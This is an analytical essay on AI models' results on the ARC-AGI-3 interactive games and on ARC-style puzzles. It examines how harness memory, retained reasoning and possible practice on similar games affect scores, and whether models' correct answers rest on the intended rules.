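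Astra needed less experience of the games than people did, but this does not mean that it understood them better. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed, so they had little reason to spend a minute thinking to save one key press. Many of them probably tried things on the screen that Astra worked out in its reasoning.

### The programs Astra wrote

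ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and execute code. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this harness as a small addition to an ordinary coding agent. After every action, the harness records the model's plan, the action and the resulting screen in a text file. The model can search this log with code, however long it gets. The harness never summarises or deletes entries, so the model can still look up a detail from the first level when it reaches the sixth.

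In the game tu93, the player must get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program called maze_solver.py to find routes. It then added fighting rules in combat_solver.py and modelled the patrols in patrol_solver.py. A fourth program, sync_state.py, compared Astra's predictions with what the game showed.

This fourth program guards against the mistake Opus 4.7 made in ka59, when it kept a false theory after its clicks stopped working. Astra also extended its earlier work as it met new mechanics. Opus 4.7, by contrast, started applying rules that the game did not have when it found a movable mirror in ar25.

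Fox and colleagues saw Anthropic's Fable 5 work the same way as Astra. It wrote a simulator of s5i5 and, on level 7, a script that ran every recorded action through the simulator. The script compared the predicted screens with the real ones, and Fable 5 used the differences to revise a rule.

Rodionov's experiment left open whether GPT-5.5 did better because of his detailed instructions or because of the extra memory and tools. The PRO-LONG results help answer this. Rodionov's prompt runs to about 600 lines, compared with about 30 in PRO-LONG. With a limit of 500 actions per game, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% on the public games in PRO-LONG and scored 45.1% in Rodionov's harness. His long instructions to write a simulator therefore seem to have added little to what the model could do with a record of the game and the ability to run code. The comparison is rough, because Rodionov's figure comes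 from one attempt per game and the two harnesses differ in other ways.

Adding the log to a coding agent that could already run code and save its own files raised scores by 15.7 to 21.0 percentage points for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. The gains were clearest in games where the current screen is not enough to work out the rules. With a larger action budget, Fable 5 reached 97.4%, counting the better of two attempts at each game.

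Astra's results in PRO-LONG are good evidence of what the model can do, even though ARC Prize treats them as the joint performance of the model and its tools. The harness supplied the log and the sandbox, but Astra decided what to model and had to infer the rules of tu93 before it could write them as code.

### From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

ARC Prize's comments on the models it tested between May and September describe fairly steady improvement and show which of the spring failures lasted longest.

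Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5% at the start of June, identified what was on the screen much faster than Opus 4.7. ARC Prize said that Opus 4.8 read games as "objects & systems, not pictures". In ar25, it had identified by frame 5 that the blue piece moved three cells left whenever the orange piece moved three cells right, and that the mirror was at column 31. It cleared the level in 24 actions. In dc22, it inferred at frame 30 that switches connected the parts of a maze, and it then cleared three levels. Opus 4.7 had used 295 actions and 17 restarts on dc22 without identifying which object it controlled.

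But early wins could still mislead Opus 4.8, which then got stuck on the fourth level of dc22. Opus 4.7 had failed in nearly the same way on ka59, according to ARC Prize's May analysis, so the problem persisted in the newer model. ARC Prize nonetheless presented it as a new failure that Opus 4.7 had not got far enough to show.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 7.8% in July and was the first model to finish one of the games in ARC Prize's official tests. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, quotes ARC Prize's explanation that Sol did better because it "correctly orients itself in a new environment first". Sol almost always found the core mechanics. In lp85, for example, it noticed that the horizontal tracks move independently. It then planned to move one tile a step to the right so that a vertical loop could move another tile without disturbing the first. Like Astra's plan in s5i5, this plan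 includes a temporary move that makes sense only if the player can predict what comes next.

Sol failed at a later stage. When a level required a longer chain of reasoning, ARC Prize wrote, "the model can't compose what it's learned into a working plan". This resembles the most common failure of the spring, in which a model identified what individual actions did but could not combine them, but Sol usually worked out the mechanics and failed only when it had to plan with them. If OpenAI is right that the harness kept discarding Sol's reasoning, long plans would have been especially hard, and Sol may be better at planning than these runs suggest.

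Opus 5 scored 30.2% later in July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model completed five public games that no model had finished before, and The Decoder adds that it played four of them at or above human level. Opus 5 also translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before.

The game ar25 shows why an equation is useful. If a vertical mirror stands at column *a* and a piece is at column *x*, its partner is at column 2*a* − *x*. With the mirror at column 31 and a piece at column 20, the partner is at column 42. The simpler rule that the pieces move in opposite directions is enough for the first level, but it doesn't cover moving the mirror, which the player can do on the second level. If the mirror moves four columns to the right and the piece stays where it is, a player who knows the equation can predict that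 the partner will move eight columns to the right.

ARC Prize's accounts of Opus 5 and Astra do not report any of the three spring failures, and its notes on Opus 4.8 do not mention the habit of mistaking new games for Breakout or Tetris. These omissions are only weak evidence that the failures are gone, because the May analysis was a search for faults in 160 replays, while the later accounts are shorter and mostly describe what the models did well. Astra still lost more than a third of the available score in the Standard harness, and ARC Prize does not explain why. If Astra lost those points because it kept relying on false theories, the old faults are rarer but still occur.

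The near-perfect scores that followed in October and November add little to the case without an analysis of the replays. They also probably do not come from the Standard harness, because GPT-6's score on the same ARC Prize list is 99.95%, which matches Astra's result in the Provider Adapter harness.

### Practice on similar games

Practice on similar games could also explain why a model needs few actions, because it would not have to discover mechanics it had already met. Developers have had access to the public games since March 2026, and The Decoder notes that ARC Prize showed an early version in summer 2025. Memorising the public games cannot explain Astra's scores on the private ones, but a developer could train a model on new games in the same style, as with the static puzzles.

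The most direct evidence concerns Opus 5. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed it after ARC-AGI-3 became public and has not explained the jump in its score. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, his own private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. If Opus 5 had simply become better at understanding new games, it should have beaten Opus 4.8 by a wide margin on both benchmarks.

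In one of Ning's puzzles, which used common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it must have recognised them from the opening screen rather than learned them by experimenting. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on data from the same genre, although his benchmark cannot show what data Anthropic used.

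Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty. He also said that a poor result on one unusual game could be an isolated failure, since Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Both points are fair, and one puzzle of each kind is too little evidence to settle the question. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. He expects developers to train hardest for the best-known benchmark first, and wider abilities to follow as researchers add more unusual cases, as he says happened with coding.

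A reader who commented on Alberto's article goes further, arguing that even a score of 100% would mean nothing. The reader says companies always beat such benchmarks by building large sets of similar games, and that a model that wins through accumulated experience hasn't had to handle something new.

This argument treats all practice as the same, but practice can teach different things. Someone who has played hundreds of puzzle games may have learned to press each key once, watch what changes and test a theory before trusting it. That person still has to build a model of each new game, but is now better at it. Practice can also teach a player to recognise many game mechanics, in which case the player does well only when a new game uses those mechanics. If Astra's training taught it how to investigate new games, the argument does not undermine ARC Prize's reading. If the training taught it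 to recognise mechanics, its low action counts partly reflect knowledge it brought to the games.

A stock of mechanics drawn only from the public games would be of little help in the private ones. But a developer's own games could cover many more mechanics, and we cannot tell from Astra's scores whether this happened. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". It may have recognised the mechanics, which would have left it less to work out, or it may have done enough of its reasoning in the replies it wrote between moves.

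The replays could help separate the two explanations. A player who infers the rules has to make some moves only to see what happens, and these should cluster around the points where new mechanics appear. A player who recognises the rules can skip these moves. Counting them in Astra's games and in the human replays would be more informative than comparing total actions.

### Hidden reasoning and closed games

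Astra's best scores and its most readable notes seem to come from different runs. The quoted notes fit the Standard harness, and ARC Prize cannot see the private reasoning that Astra carried from turn to turn in the Provider Adapter harness. The examples from s5i5 and tu93 also come from public games. The claim that Astra built world models of the private games therefore rests mainly on how few actions it used there and on how it behaved elsewhere. This is a reasonable inference, since the private games are harder and lucky tricks are less likely to work in them, but ARC Prize could not check it against Astra's private reasoning.

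A model may write readable notes without using them to choose its moves. Astra could write a sensible plan and then choose each move from the screen alone. The list of controls is the note it is most likely to use, because nothing on the screen labels (39,4) as the control that shortens the colour-9 part. If Astra carries nothing forward except its notes, it has to look up the control or find it again by clicking. A researcher could test this by swapping two coordinates in the notes. If Astra then clicked the wrong control, the notes were guiding its play.

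How far the results extend beyond these games is a separate question. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Kamradt called Astra "a meaningful step change" in the same announcement. But ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games are deterministic and have fixed mechanics and goals.

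In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result. One failed prediction is enough to show that something in the model is wrong, and a short program can describe the game exactly. This makes a check like sync_state.py very powerful. It would be much less powerful with chance events or other people, where a failed prediction might come from a bad model or from chance. A player would need many observations to tell which. ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether Astra can learn efficiently under those conditions.

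## The view that scores mostly reflect how the test is run

GPT-6 Astra's best scores on the private games were 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. OpenAI had argued in July 2026 that such differences matter, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. That score puzzled the company because Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed and won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders reviewed some of Sol's attempts at ARC-AGI-3 and found that the model seemed confused, as ARC Prize had found with GPT-5.5. They traced much of the confusion to two features of the official harness.

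### What the official harness discarded

On each turn, the harness sent the model the record of the game so far, ending with the current screen as text. The model reasoned in private and then wrote a reply containing a move. The harness made the move, added the reply and the new screen to the record, and deleted the private reasoning. On the next turn, the model had its past moves and any brief notes beside them, but not the reasoning behind them.

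The harness also limited the record to 175,000 characters and dropped the oldest messages once it passed that limit. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record held at most 42 screens. By a model's 200th action, the record contained nothing from before about the 158th. The model's notes were in the same record, so a note from level 1 was also dropped after about 42 turns unless the model copied it into a later reply.

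OpenAI trains its models to reason in private messages that stay in the conversation, and ChatGPT and Codex also keep those messages. This training puts little pressure on a model to learn to copy its plans into its replies. The harness therefore removed information and put the model in a situation unlike its training.

### Why forgetting can look like a missing world model

A model can work out what a key does from two consecutive screens, even if it has forgotten everything else. For example, if a container points up before a key press and to the right afterwards, the key rotates the container. Learning that the container's orientation decides which side takes the paint is harder, because the model must compare several dips that may be dozens of moves apart. The screen also doesn't record which theories the model has rejected in its private reasoning, so a rejected theory can look promising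 again on the next turn. A model in this position would make correct local observations but keep changing its plans.

Forgetting its reasoning between turns can greatly reduce a model's chance of completing a level. Suppose a level takes ten moves that all depend on one theory, and the model has a 60% chance of working it out on any given turn. If its reasoning persists, it has a 97% chance of finding the theory within four turns, and can then use it for the rest of the level. If it has to start again every turn, its chance of having the right theory on all ten turns is only 0.6%.

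| Chance of working out the theory on one turn | Chance of doing so ten turns in a row |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The real effect is probably smaller, because some moves are right under several theories and a model that reads almost the same record twice will often reach the same conclusion. But the calculation shows how a moderate improvement in reasoning could produce a very large rise in score for a model that has to rebuild its theory every turn.

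The claim that a model "has no world model" can mean either that the model cannot form one or that the model and harness together do not retain one. If a model works out a correct theory on most turns but the harness keeps none of it, only the second is true.

### What happened when Sol kept its reasoning

Bigio and Sanders ran Sol on the public games with two settings changed. One kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, which OpenAI calls compaction, summarised a long history instead of dropping the oldest part. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens, the units of text a model produces. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI sells both the model and the service that offers these settings, so it has an interest in this result.

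The fall in tokens is good evidence for OpenAI's explanation. If Sol had been working out the game from scratch on every turn, keeping its reasoning should shorten its thinking before each move, which is what OpenAI saw. A larger memory window cannot explain the gain, because although OpenAI set its limit at 175,000 tokens instead of characters, nearly all the text is grids, in which each character takes one token.

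OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two settings, so its result doesn't show how much each contributed. With both settings on, Sol still missed more than 60% of the available score. Alberto had suggested earlier in July that getting from 7.8% to 50% would take better scaffolding and no longer "higher smarts". The two settings took Sol a good part of the way to 50%, but that result was on the public games.

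The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored on the private games. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones. If the same ratio held with the new settings, Sol would score about 22% on the private games, less than Opus 5.

ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which set of games is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly more difficult, but ARC Prize says in its testing policy that the public games are harder than the ones it uses to test commercial models. Sol's two official scores fit the paper's description.

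Harnesses have also raised scores for models from other companies. NVIDIA reports that its AVO agent system raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports almost the same score for Opus 5 in a general-purpose harness. Both companies are promoting their own software. Outsiders can normally run only the public games, so the 30% and 100% scores probably come from different sets of games as well as different harnesses.

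Memory and tools do not guarantee a high score, however. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, an agent harness, to play the games with memory and code execution. According to ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, OpenClaw scored 5.2% in May 2026. In the same month, GPT-5.5 averaged 58% in Rodionov's harness, which also offered memory and code. How much a harness adds therefore depends on how it is built and which model uses it.

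### Astra with more and less reasoning

ARC Prize tested Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it replies. All scores below come from the private games. The last column is the Provider Adapter score minus the Standard score.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
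| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

Reasoning effort made a difference of 45 points in the Standard harness and about three in the Provider Adapter harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

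The pattern suggests that reasoning can partly replace memory. A model that thinks hard on every turn can often rebuild the theory it has lost, so from low effort upwards, the difference between the harnesses shrinks as effort rises. But rebuilding the theory takes extra tokens and time. In the 167 cases where Astra finished the same game at the same effort level in both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took a little over a quarter of the time.

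Reasoning effort might still matter once a model has a memory. Astra's scores in the Provider Adapter harness are so close to 100% that extra effort could hardly raise them, but on harder games, effort might matter in that harness too.

In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none but only 17.5% with it set to low, the opposite of the expected order. ARC Prize runs each test once, so chance may account for part of this gap, but probably not all of it. Even if every game were scored all or nothing, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two such runs on 55 games by about 8 points, and the observed difference is about 18.

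One possible explanation is that Astra, when it had no private reasoning, worked through the game in its visible replies, which the Standard harness can carry forward. With low effort, it may instead have reasoned briefly in private, which the harness discarded, and then written a short reply. The run with no reasoning effort was the most expensive of all, which fits this explanation. But Astra also got further in that run, so it may have cost more because it took more moves. ARC Prize could check the explanation by comparing the length of Astra's replies at the two settings.

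In the "none" row, the Provider Adapter harness raised the score by 61.5 points. If that setting really turns private reasoning off, the harness had no hidden reasoning to preserve, so the gain probably came from how it handles long histories. In that case, OpenAI's second complaint, about losing old messages, would matter at least as much as its first.

Much of the launch coverage, including TNW's, put Sol's 7.8% beside Astra's 99.9%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the Provider Adapter harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scores 55 points higher than Sol. Moving Astra to the Provider Adapter harness adds another 37 points. The harness therefore accounts for a large part of the headline jump, but the change of model accounts for more. Sol had reached only 38.3% with similar settings used by OpenAI, and on a different set of games, so the harness alone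 cannot produce a score like Astra's.

### ARC Prize's case for a plain interface

ARC Prize first answers that the official harness did let models carry information from one turn to the next. Its original prompt ended with "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn", so a model could write down its theory and read it again later. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* confirms that the harness accepts free text as long as it contains a valid action, so a model could write a page of notes before its move.

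ARC Prize tested Sol after rewriting this prompt to invite notes explicitly, so an unclear prompt is a weak explanation for Sol's 7.8% score. ARC Prize can fairly say that Sol was able to keep notes and used them badly. But at least in the version that OpenAI describes, the oldest notes were dropped, and a model needed this information to keep copying its best notes forward.

ARC Prize's second answer is that the test is meant to measure how a system handles problems nobody prepared it for. It believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games through a minimal interface. Using the same interface for every company also makes the scores comparable. Astra's 62.7% gives this position some support, because it shows that a model can score that high with only the notes it chooses to keep.

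ARC Prize's case is weaker when it compares AI systems with people. It says both received identical information, which is true of the screens and the prompt. But a person who works out on one move that a key turns the container still remembers this on the next. To match the official harness, people would have to forget their thoughts after every move and rely on what they had written down. Nobody has tested people this way, but their scores would surely fall.

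*ARC-AGI-3* itself contains an argument for allowing retained reasoning. It predicts that AI companies will build the best general ideas from harness research into the services they sell, as happened with chain-of-thought, the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps. Researchers first added chain-of-thought to GPT-3 from outside, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. Retained reasoning and compaction are now standard features of OpenAI's service, so by the same logic they belong to the system under test. The forum writer momom2 makes a similar objection in *momom2's shortform*, comparing the ban on harnesses to banning chain-of-thought on ARC-AGI-1.

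Chollet largely accepted this point in July. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. But he called general-purpose settings fair if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are open to all users of a company's service. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but said this was acceptable if ARC Prize reported the settings and costs clearly. By September, ARC Prize was running both harnesses on Astra.

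Unequal test conditions may also have affected the earlier scores. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features already available in Anthropic's interface. If it did, Opus 5's 30.2% is weaker evidence that a model could succeed under the conditions Sol faced, because Opus 5 may have had better memory.

### The Duke harness

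ARC Prize's main evidence against special harnesses comes from tests it ran before the launch. Researchers, including a team at Duke University, built harnesses for three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. ARC Prize then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. The Duke harness raised Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but left it at 0.0% on bp35. ARC Prize concludes that success with such a harness does not carry over to unseen games.

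The example supports a weaker conclusion. The Duke team did not design its harness for either tr87 or bp35, so the 97.1% on tr87 is a success on an unseen game. The bp35 result shows that the harness doesn't help on every game, but bp35 is one of the hardest public games for people, while half of the people who tried tr87 finished it.

Later results suggest that Opus 4.6 was part of the problem. Fox and Wang, who had worked on the Duke harness, later built PRO-LONG, in which Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 97.4% on the 25 public games. A zero on any one game would have kept the average at or below 96%, so Fable 5 must have made some progress on bp35. Fable 5 was a newer model in a different harness, but both harnesses let the model search its own history with code.

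An approach that ARC Prize (2026) describes as "similar to the Duke Harness" also did well in ARC Prize's own competition, which uses private games. The first milestone prize, for the period up to 30 June, went to an entry by Tufa Labs in which a small open model plays by writing and running Python. An entry can win without a high score, but the result suggests that this kind of help can be useful on unseen games.

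ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep such harnesses off its main leaderboard, since the scores would partly reflect the harness designers' work. This objection is weaker for retained reasoning and compaction, which give the model no information about games.

### How 100% of people's games became 48% of their score

ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is compatible with OpenAI's estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public ones, because a game counts as solvable if at least two people finish it.

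In ka59, for example, only three of the ten players finished, although one other cleared six of the seven levels and another cleared five. If all ten had played at the baseline pace on the levels they cleared, their average score for the game would be 44%. Players who finish in more moves than the baseline lower the average further.

Alberto's claim that humans reliably score above 90% is therefore wrong for the typical tester, at least on the public games. Momom2, working only from the graphs in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, estimated the human average at between 40% and 80%, which is consistent with OpenAI's figure.

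Momom2 also calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get the result it wanted. The criticism is partly right, because the rule for including games favours people. If only one person in ten could finish a game, there would be a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers finished it, and the game could then count as 100% solvable. But the human data suggest that this affected few of the public games. Twenty of the 25 had four or more finishers, and only bp35 and sp80 had as few as two.

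How well Sol appears to do depends on which human score it is compared with. Its 38.3% with retained reasoning seems poor next to "100%", but it is only ten points below the average tester on the same games. In the official harness, Sol was 35 points below the average tester. The models from the spring do poorly by either comparison, with official scores below 1%.

### What a low score leaves open

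A low score in the Standard harness shows that a model failed to work out and finish many games in that setup. The model may still be able to build a world model, since Sol and Astra both did much better when they kept more of their own work. A low score in both harnesses would be much stronger evidence that the ability is missing. A high score in the Standard harness is easier to interpret, because a model is unlikely to do better after losing its reasoning.

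Forgetting would explain some of the failures ARC Prize found in the spring better than others. It fits GPT-5.5's trouble settling on a theory very well, because a model that forgets why it rejected Tetris as a theory may well consider it again. But the model may have had more notes to use in the analysis mode that produced these traces than in the official test.

Forgetting explains less of the most common failure, in which a model knows what individual keys do but has no correct theory of the game. Forgetting could prevent a model from comparing moves that are far apart. But in cd82, Opus 4.7 knew what both keys did by step 6, when all the screens were still in its record, and its reasoning never connected the two facts into a theory that it could later have forgotten.

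Models mistook new games for familiar ones because of what they had learned in training, so memory loss cannot have caused those mistakes, but it could have made them last longer. A model that cannot remember earlier turns may think on each turn that the game looks like Breakout, even if it has already tested that idea.

The cases in which Opus 4.7 won a level without learning the game give this view mixed support. In ar25, Opus discovered the movable mirror at step 227. If the 175,000-character limit applied to that run, the screens from its early moves were no longer in the record by then, which may have contributed to its confusion. In ka59, Opus cleared the first level in 37 actions, so much of that level could still have been in the record when the second began. Its theory of what a click did was also wrong from the start, so a better memory could have corrected the theory only if Opus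 had used the record of its failed clicks to question it.

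## Whether correct answers rest on the intended rule

Static puzzles avoid most of the memory problems that complicate the games. The model sees all the examples at once and gives one answer, so the harness has nothing to discard between turns. A right answer can still come from the wrong rule, as in the falling-block puzzle. Researchers have tried to measure how often this happens by asking models to state their rules, changing the characters in the grids, and making models use one rule several times.

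### Sorting stated rules by hand

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025, revised 2026), Beger, Yi and colleagues asked models to state a rule as well as produce a grid. They used ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles that Moskvichev and colleagues built in 2023 around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 tasks, all meant to be easy for people. The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025. The human answers came from the 2023 study.

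In the text version, each grid was a block of digits, with one digit per colour. The team read the models' rules and sorted them into intended rules, unintended rules that fit the examples, and incorrect rules that did not.

In one task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude's stated rule matched this almost word for word. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This fits all the examples by coincidence, so the team classed it as unintended. It led to a wrong answer on the test grid. o3's rule, to remove all the smallest objects, was incorrect because it did not fit the examples.

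Two invented grids show how these rules differ. Each has four three-cell objects, one above another. From top to bottom, their colour numbers are 1, 4, 5, 2 in the first grid and 4, 1, 5, 2 in the second.

| Rule | Removed from the first grid | Removed from the second grid |
|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom objects (intended) | Top and bottom | Top and bottom |
| Two smallest, lower colour number first (Gemini) | Top and bottom | Second and bottom |
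| All of the smallest (o3) | All four | All four |

A person looking at the pictures would see the second grid as the first with two colours swapped. Under Gemini's rule, the swap changes which objects disappear, even though the designers chose the number for each colour arbitrarily.

An unintended rule can also produce the right grid. Another task shows a row of colours and asks for the middle one. Claude's rule was to take the colours that occur least often, sort them by number and return the second smallest. For the row 2, 4, 7, both rules give 4. For the row 4, 2, 7, the middle colour is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 4. The two rules happened to agree on the test row.

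### How many correct answers had the intended rule

The table gives the results for text with medium reasoning effort and access to Python. The last two columns combine the paper's accuracy figures with its counts of rules.

| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule | Tasks with a correct grid and the intended rule | Tasks with the intended rule, whatever the grid |
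|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27.2% | 55% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27.6% | 44% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 18.6% | 44% | 57% |
| People | 73% | 7.3% | 54% to 68% | Unknown |

o3 scored highest, 77.1%, in a run without Python, but 31.6% of its correct grids in that run had an unintended or incorrect rule. Its accuracy was slightly higher than people's. Counting only correct grids with the intended rule, it was between about level with people and 13 points behind them, depending on how many of the unclassifiable human rules were the intended ones.

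Claude and o3 found the intended rule equally often, but o3 produced many more correct grids, partly because Claude often didn't use the format the prompt asked for. Accepting other formats raised Claude's score without Python from 60.2% to 72.5%. A ranking by accuracy therefore partly measures how well models follow formatting instructions.

Some unintended rules used the order of the colour numbers, as Gemini's did, and others checked which cells touch instead of identifying objects. For a puzzle about which shape lies at the bottom of a stack, Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This would have worked on all three test grids, so even three right answers would not have shown that the rule was unintended. Unintended rules were most common in this group of puzzles about overlapping shapes, where they made up 71% of the rules that fitted the examples,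 compared with an average of 30% across all the concepts.

### The reverse error with pictures

When the models got pictures instead of digits, their accuracy fell sharply and understated how often they had found the intended rule. The highest accuracy was 29.2%, from o3 with Python, but o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of tasks. Its grid was wrong on about half of those tasks. Gemini stated the intended rule on 23.5% of tasks and drew 5.8% of the grids correctly, while Claude stated it on 14.4% and drew 6.9% correctly.

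Poor perception explains much of this. The team found visual errors, such as a wrong grid size or an object one cell out of place, on 49% of tasks for o3 and 77% for Gemini. o3 also found the intended rule less often with pictures than with text (40% compared with 57%), so poor perception seems to have made it harder to work out the rule as well as to draw the answer.

Banwait's experiment with the game ls20 had the opposite result. Pictures helped Gemini 3.1 Pro finish a level. That model is newer, and it only had to choose a move. A ConceptARC answer must have every cell right, so a model that miscounts the rows fails even if it understands the puzzle.

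### How far the comparison with people holds

The people in the study saw pictures, while the high-scoring models read digits. People who had to read digits might also notice that the larger number always wins. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this, but they say it doesn't affect their main point that a high score on digits does not establish humanlike abstraction.

Digits alone probably don't explain the unintended rules. When the tasks were shown as pictures, 19.3% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended rule, almost the same as the 20.9% with text. But this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of digits, because o3 could use Python to convert the pictures to numbers and had to answer in digits.

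The gap between 7% and 27% is also uncertain, because the team could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers, which were missing or unclear. If all of these rules were unintended or incorrect, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. If they resembled the rest, it would be 9%. The second figure is much more plausible, since someone who explains a rule carelessly may still have used the intended one. The 2023 study didn't collect rules for wrong answers, so nobody knows how often people found the right rule but drew the wrong grid.

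Sorting the rules also took judgement. Four members of the team independently classified the same 192 rules, and any two of them agreed on 85% of the rules on average. The raters could often have guessed which rules a model wrote, because a rule about cell values is an obvious sign of one.

A model's rule for a task can change from one run to the next. The team ran each model three times on 48 of the tasks, and only about 55% of the time did all three of a model's rules for a task fall into the same class. Two runs of o3 agreed 68% of the time, compared with 47% if the classes were drawn at random in the same proportions. Some of this variation may come from the raters. But the totals were stable, so the study is better evidence of how often o3 used unintended rules than of how it solves any particular puzzle.

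### Replacing the digits with symbols

If a model relies on the order of the colour numbers, removing the numbers should lower its score. Beger and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1, and left everything else unchanged.

| Benchmark | Run | Digits | Symbols |
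|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | First | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Second | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | First | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Second | 23.5% | 13.5% |

The team concludes that training on ARC puzzles has overfitted GPT-5.2 to the digits, and that the model may also use numerical shortcuts. This fits ARC Prize's observation that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code without being told it. But GPT-5.2 kept most of its score after the change, so most of its success on ARC-AGI-1 cannot depend on the digits.

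The drop may also occur simply because language models read the symbols less accurately, since they were trained on far more tables of digits than tables of punctuation marks. An older experiment gives some evidence against this explanation. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced digits with symbols in small matrix puzzles, and GPT models did about as well as before except on one type of problem. However, those matrices were much smaller than ARC grids and therefore easier to read.

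A better test would be to give a model the same puzzle several times, with the colours numbered differently each time. A model that uses the intended rule should always draw the same picture, while one that relies on number order will often change its answer. The characters would stay familiar, so trouble reading them could not explain the changes.

### Five uses of one rule

Someone who understands a puzzle's rule can do more with it than complete one grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, September 2026) tested five other uses of the rule on the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The name alludes to "Potemkin understanding", Mancoridis and colleagues' term for cases where a model answers questions about a concept correctly but fails closely related ones that a person who understood the concept would get right.

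| Use | What the model has to do | In the falling-block puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a program that carries out the rule | Drop the block to the floor from any height |
| Classification | Judge whether each of five new pairs follows the rule | Reject a pair in which the block stops in mid-air |
| Constrained generation | Make a new pair that follows the rule | Draw a block in the air, then on the floor |
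| Editing | Repair a pair that breaks the rule | Move a hovering block down to the floor |
| Inversion | Find an input that leads to a given output | Draw the block somewhere above its final place |

A program checks each answer. For 394 of the 400 puzzles, the team reused programs that other researchers or competitors had written, and it wrote the other six itself.

Some of these uses would expose an unintended rule more easily than others. A solver who thinks blocks always drop three rows could pass generation and inversion by always starting the block three rows up. The same solver's program would fail on any test grid with a different gap, and the team tests each program on about 300 grids. This may partly explain why inversion was the easiest use and definition and classification were the hardest. The team also noticed that models often made the simplest valid example.

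The team tested five models from the first half of 2026, mostly at low reasoning effort. It also wrote 50 new puzzles, called P-ARC, which could not have been in any model's training data. The "all five" columns give the share of puzzles on which a model passed all five uses.

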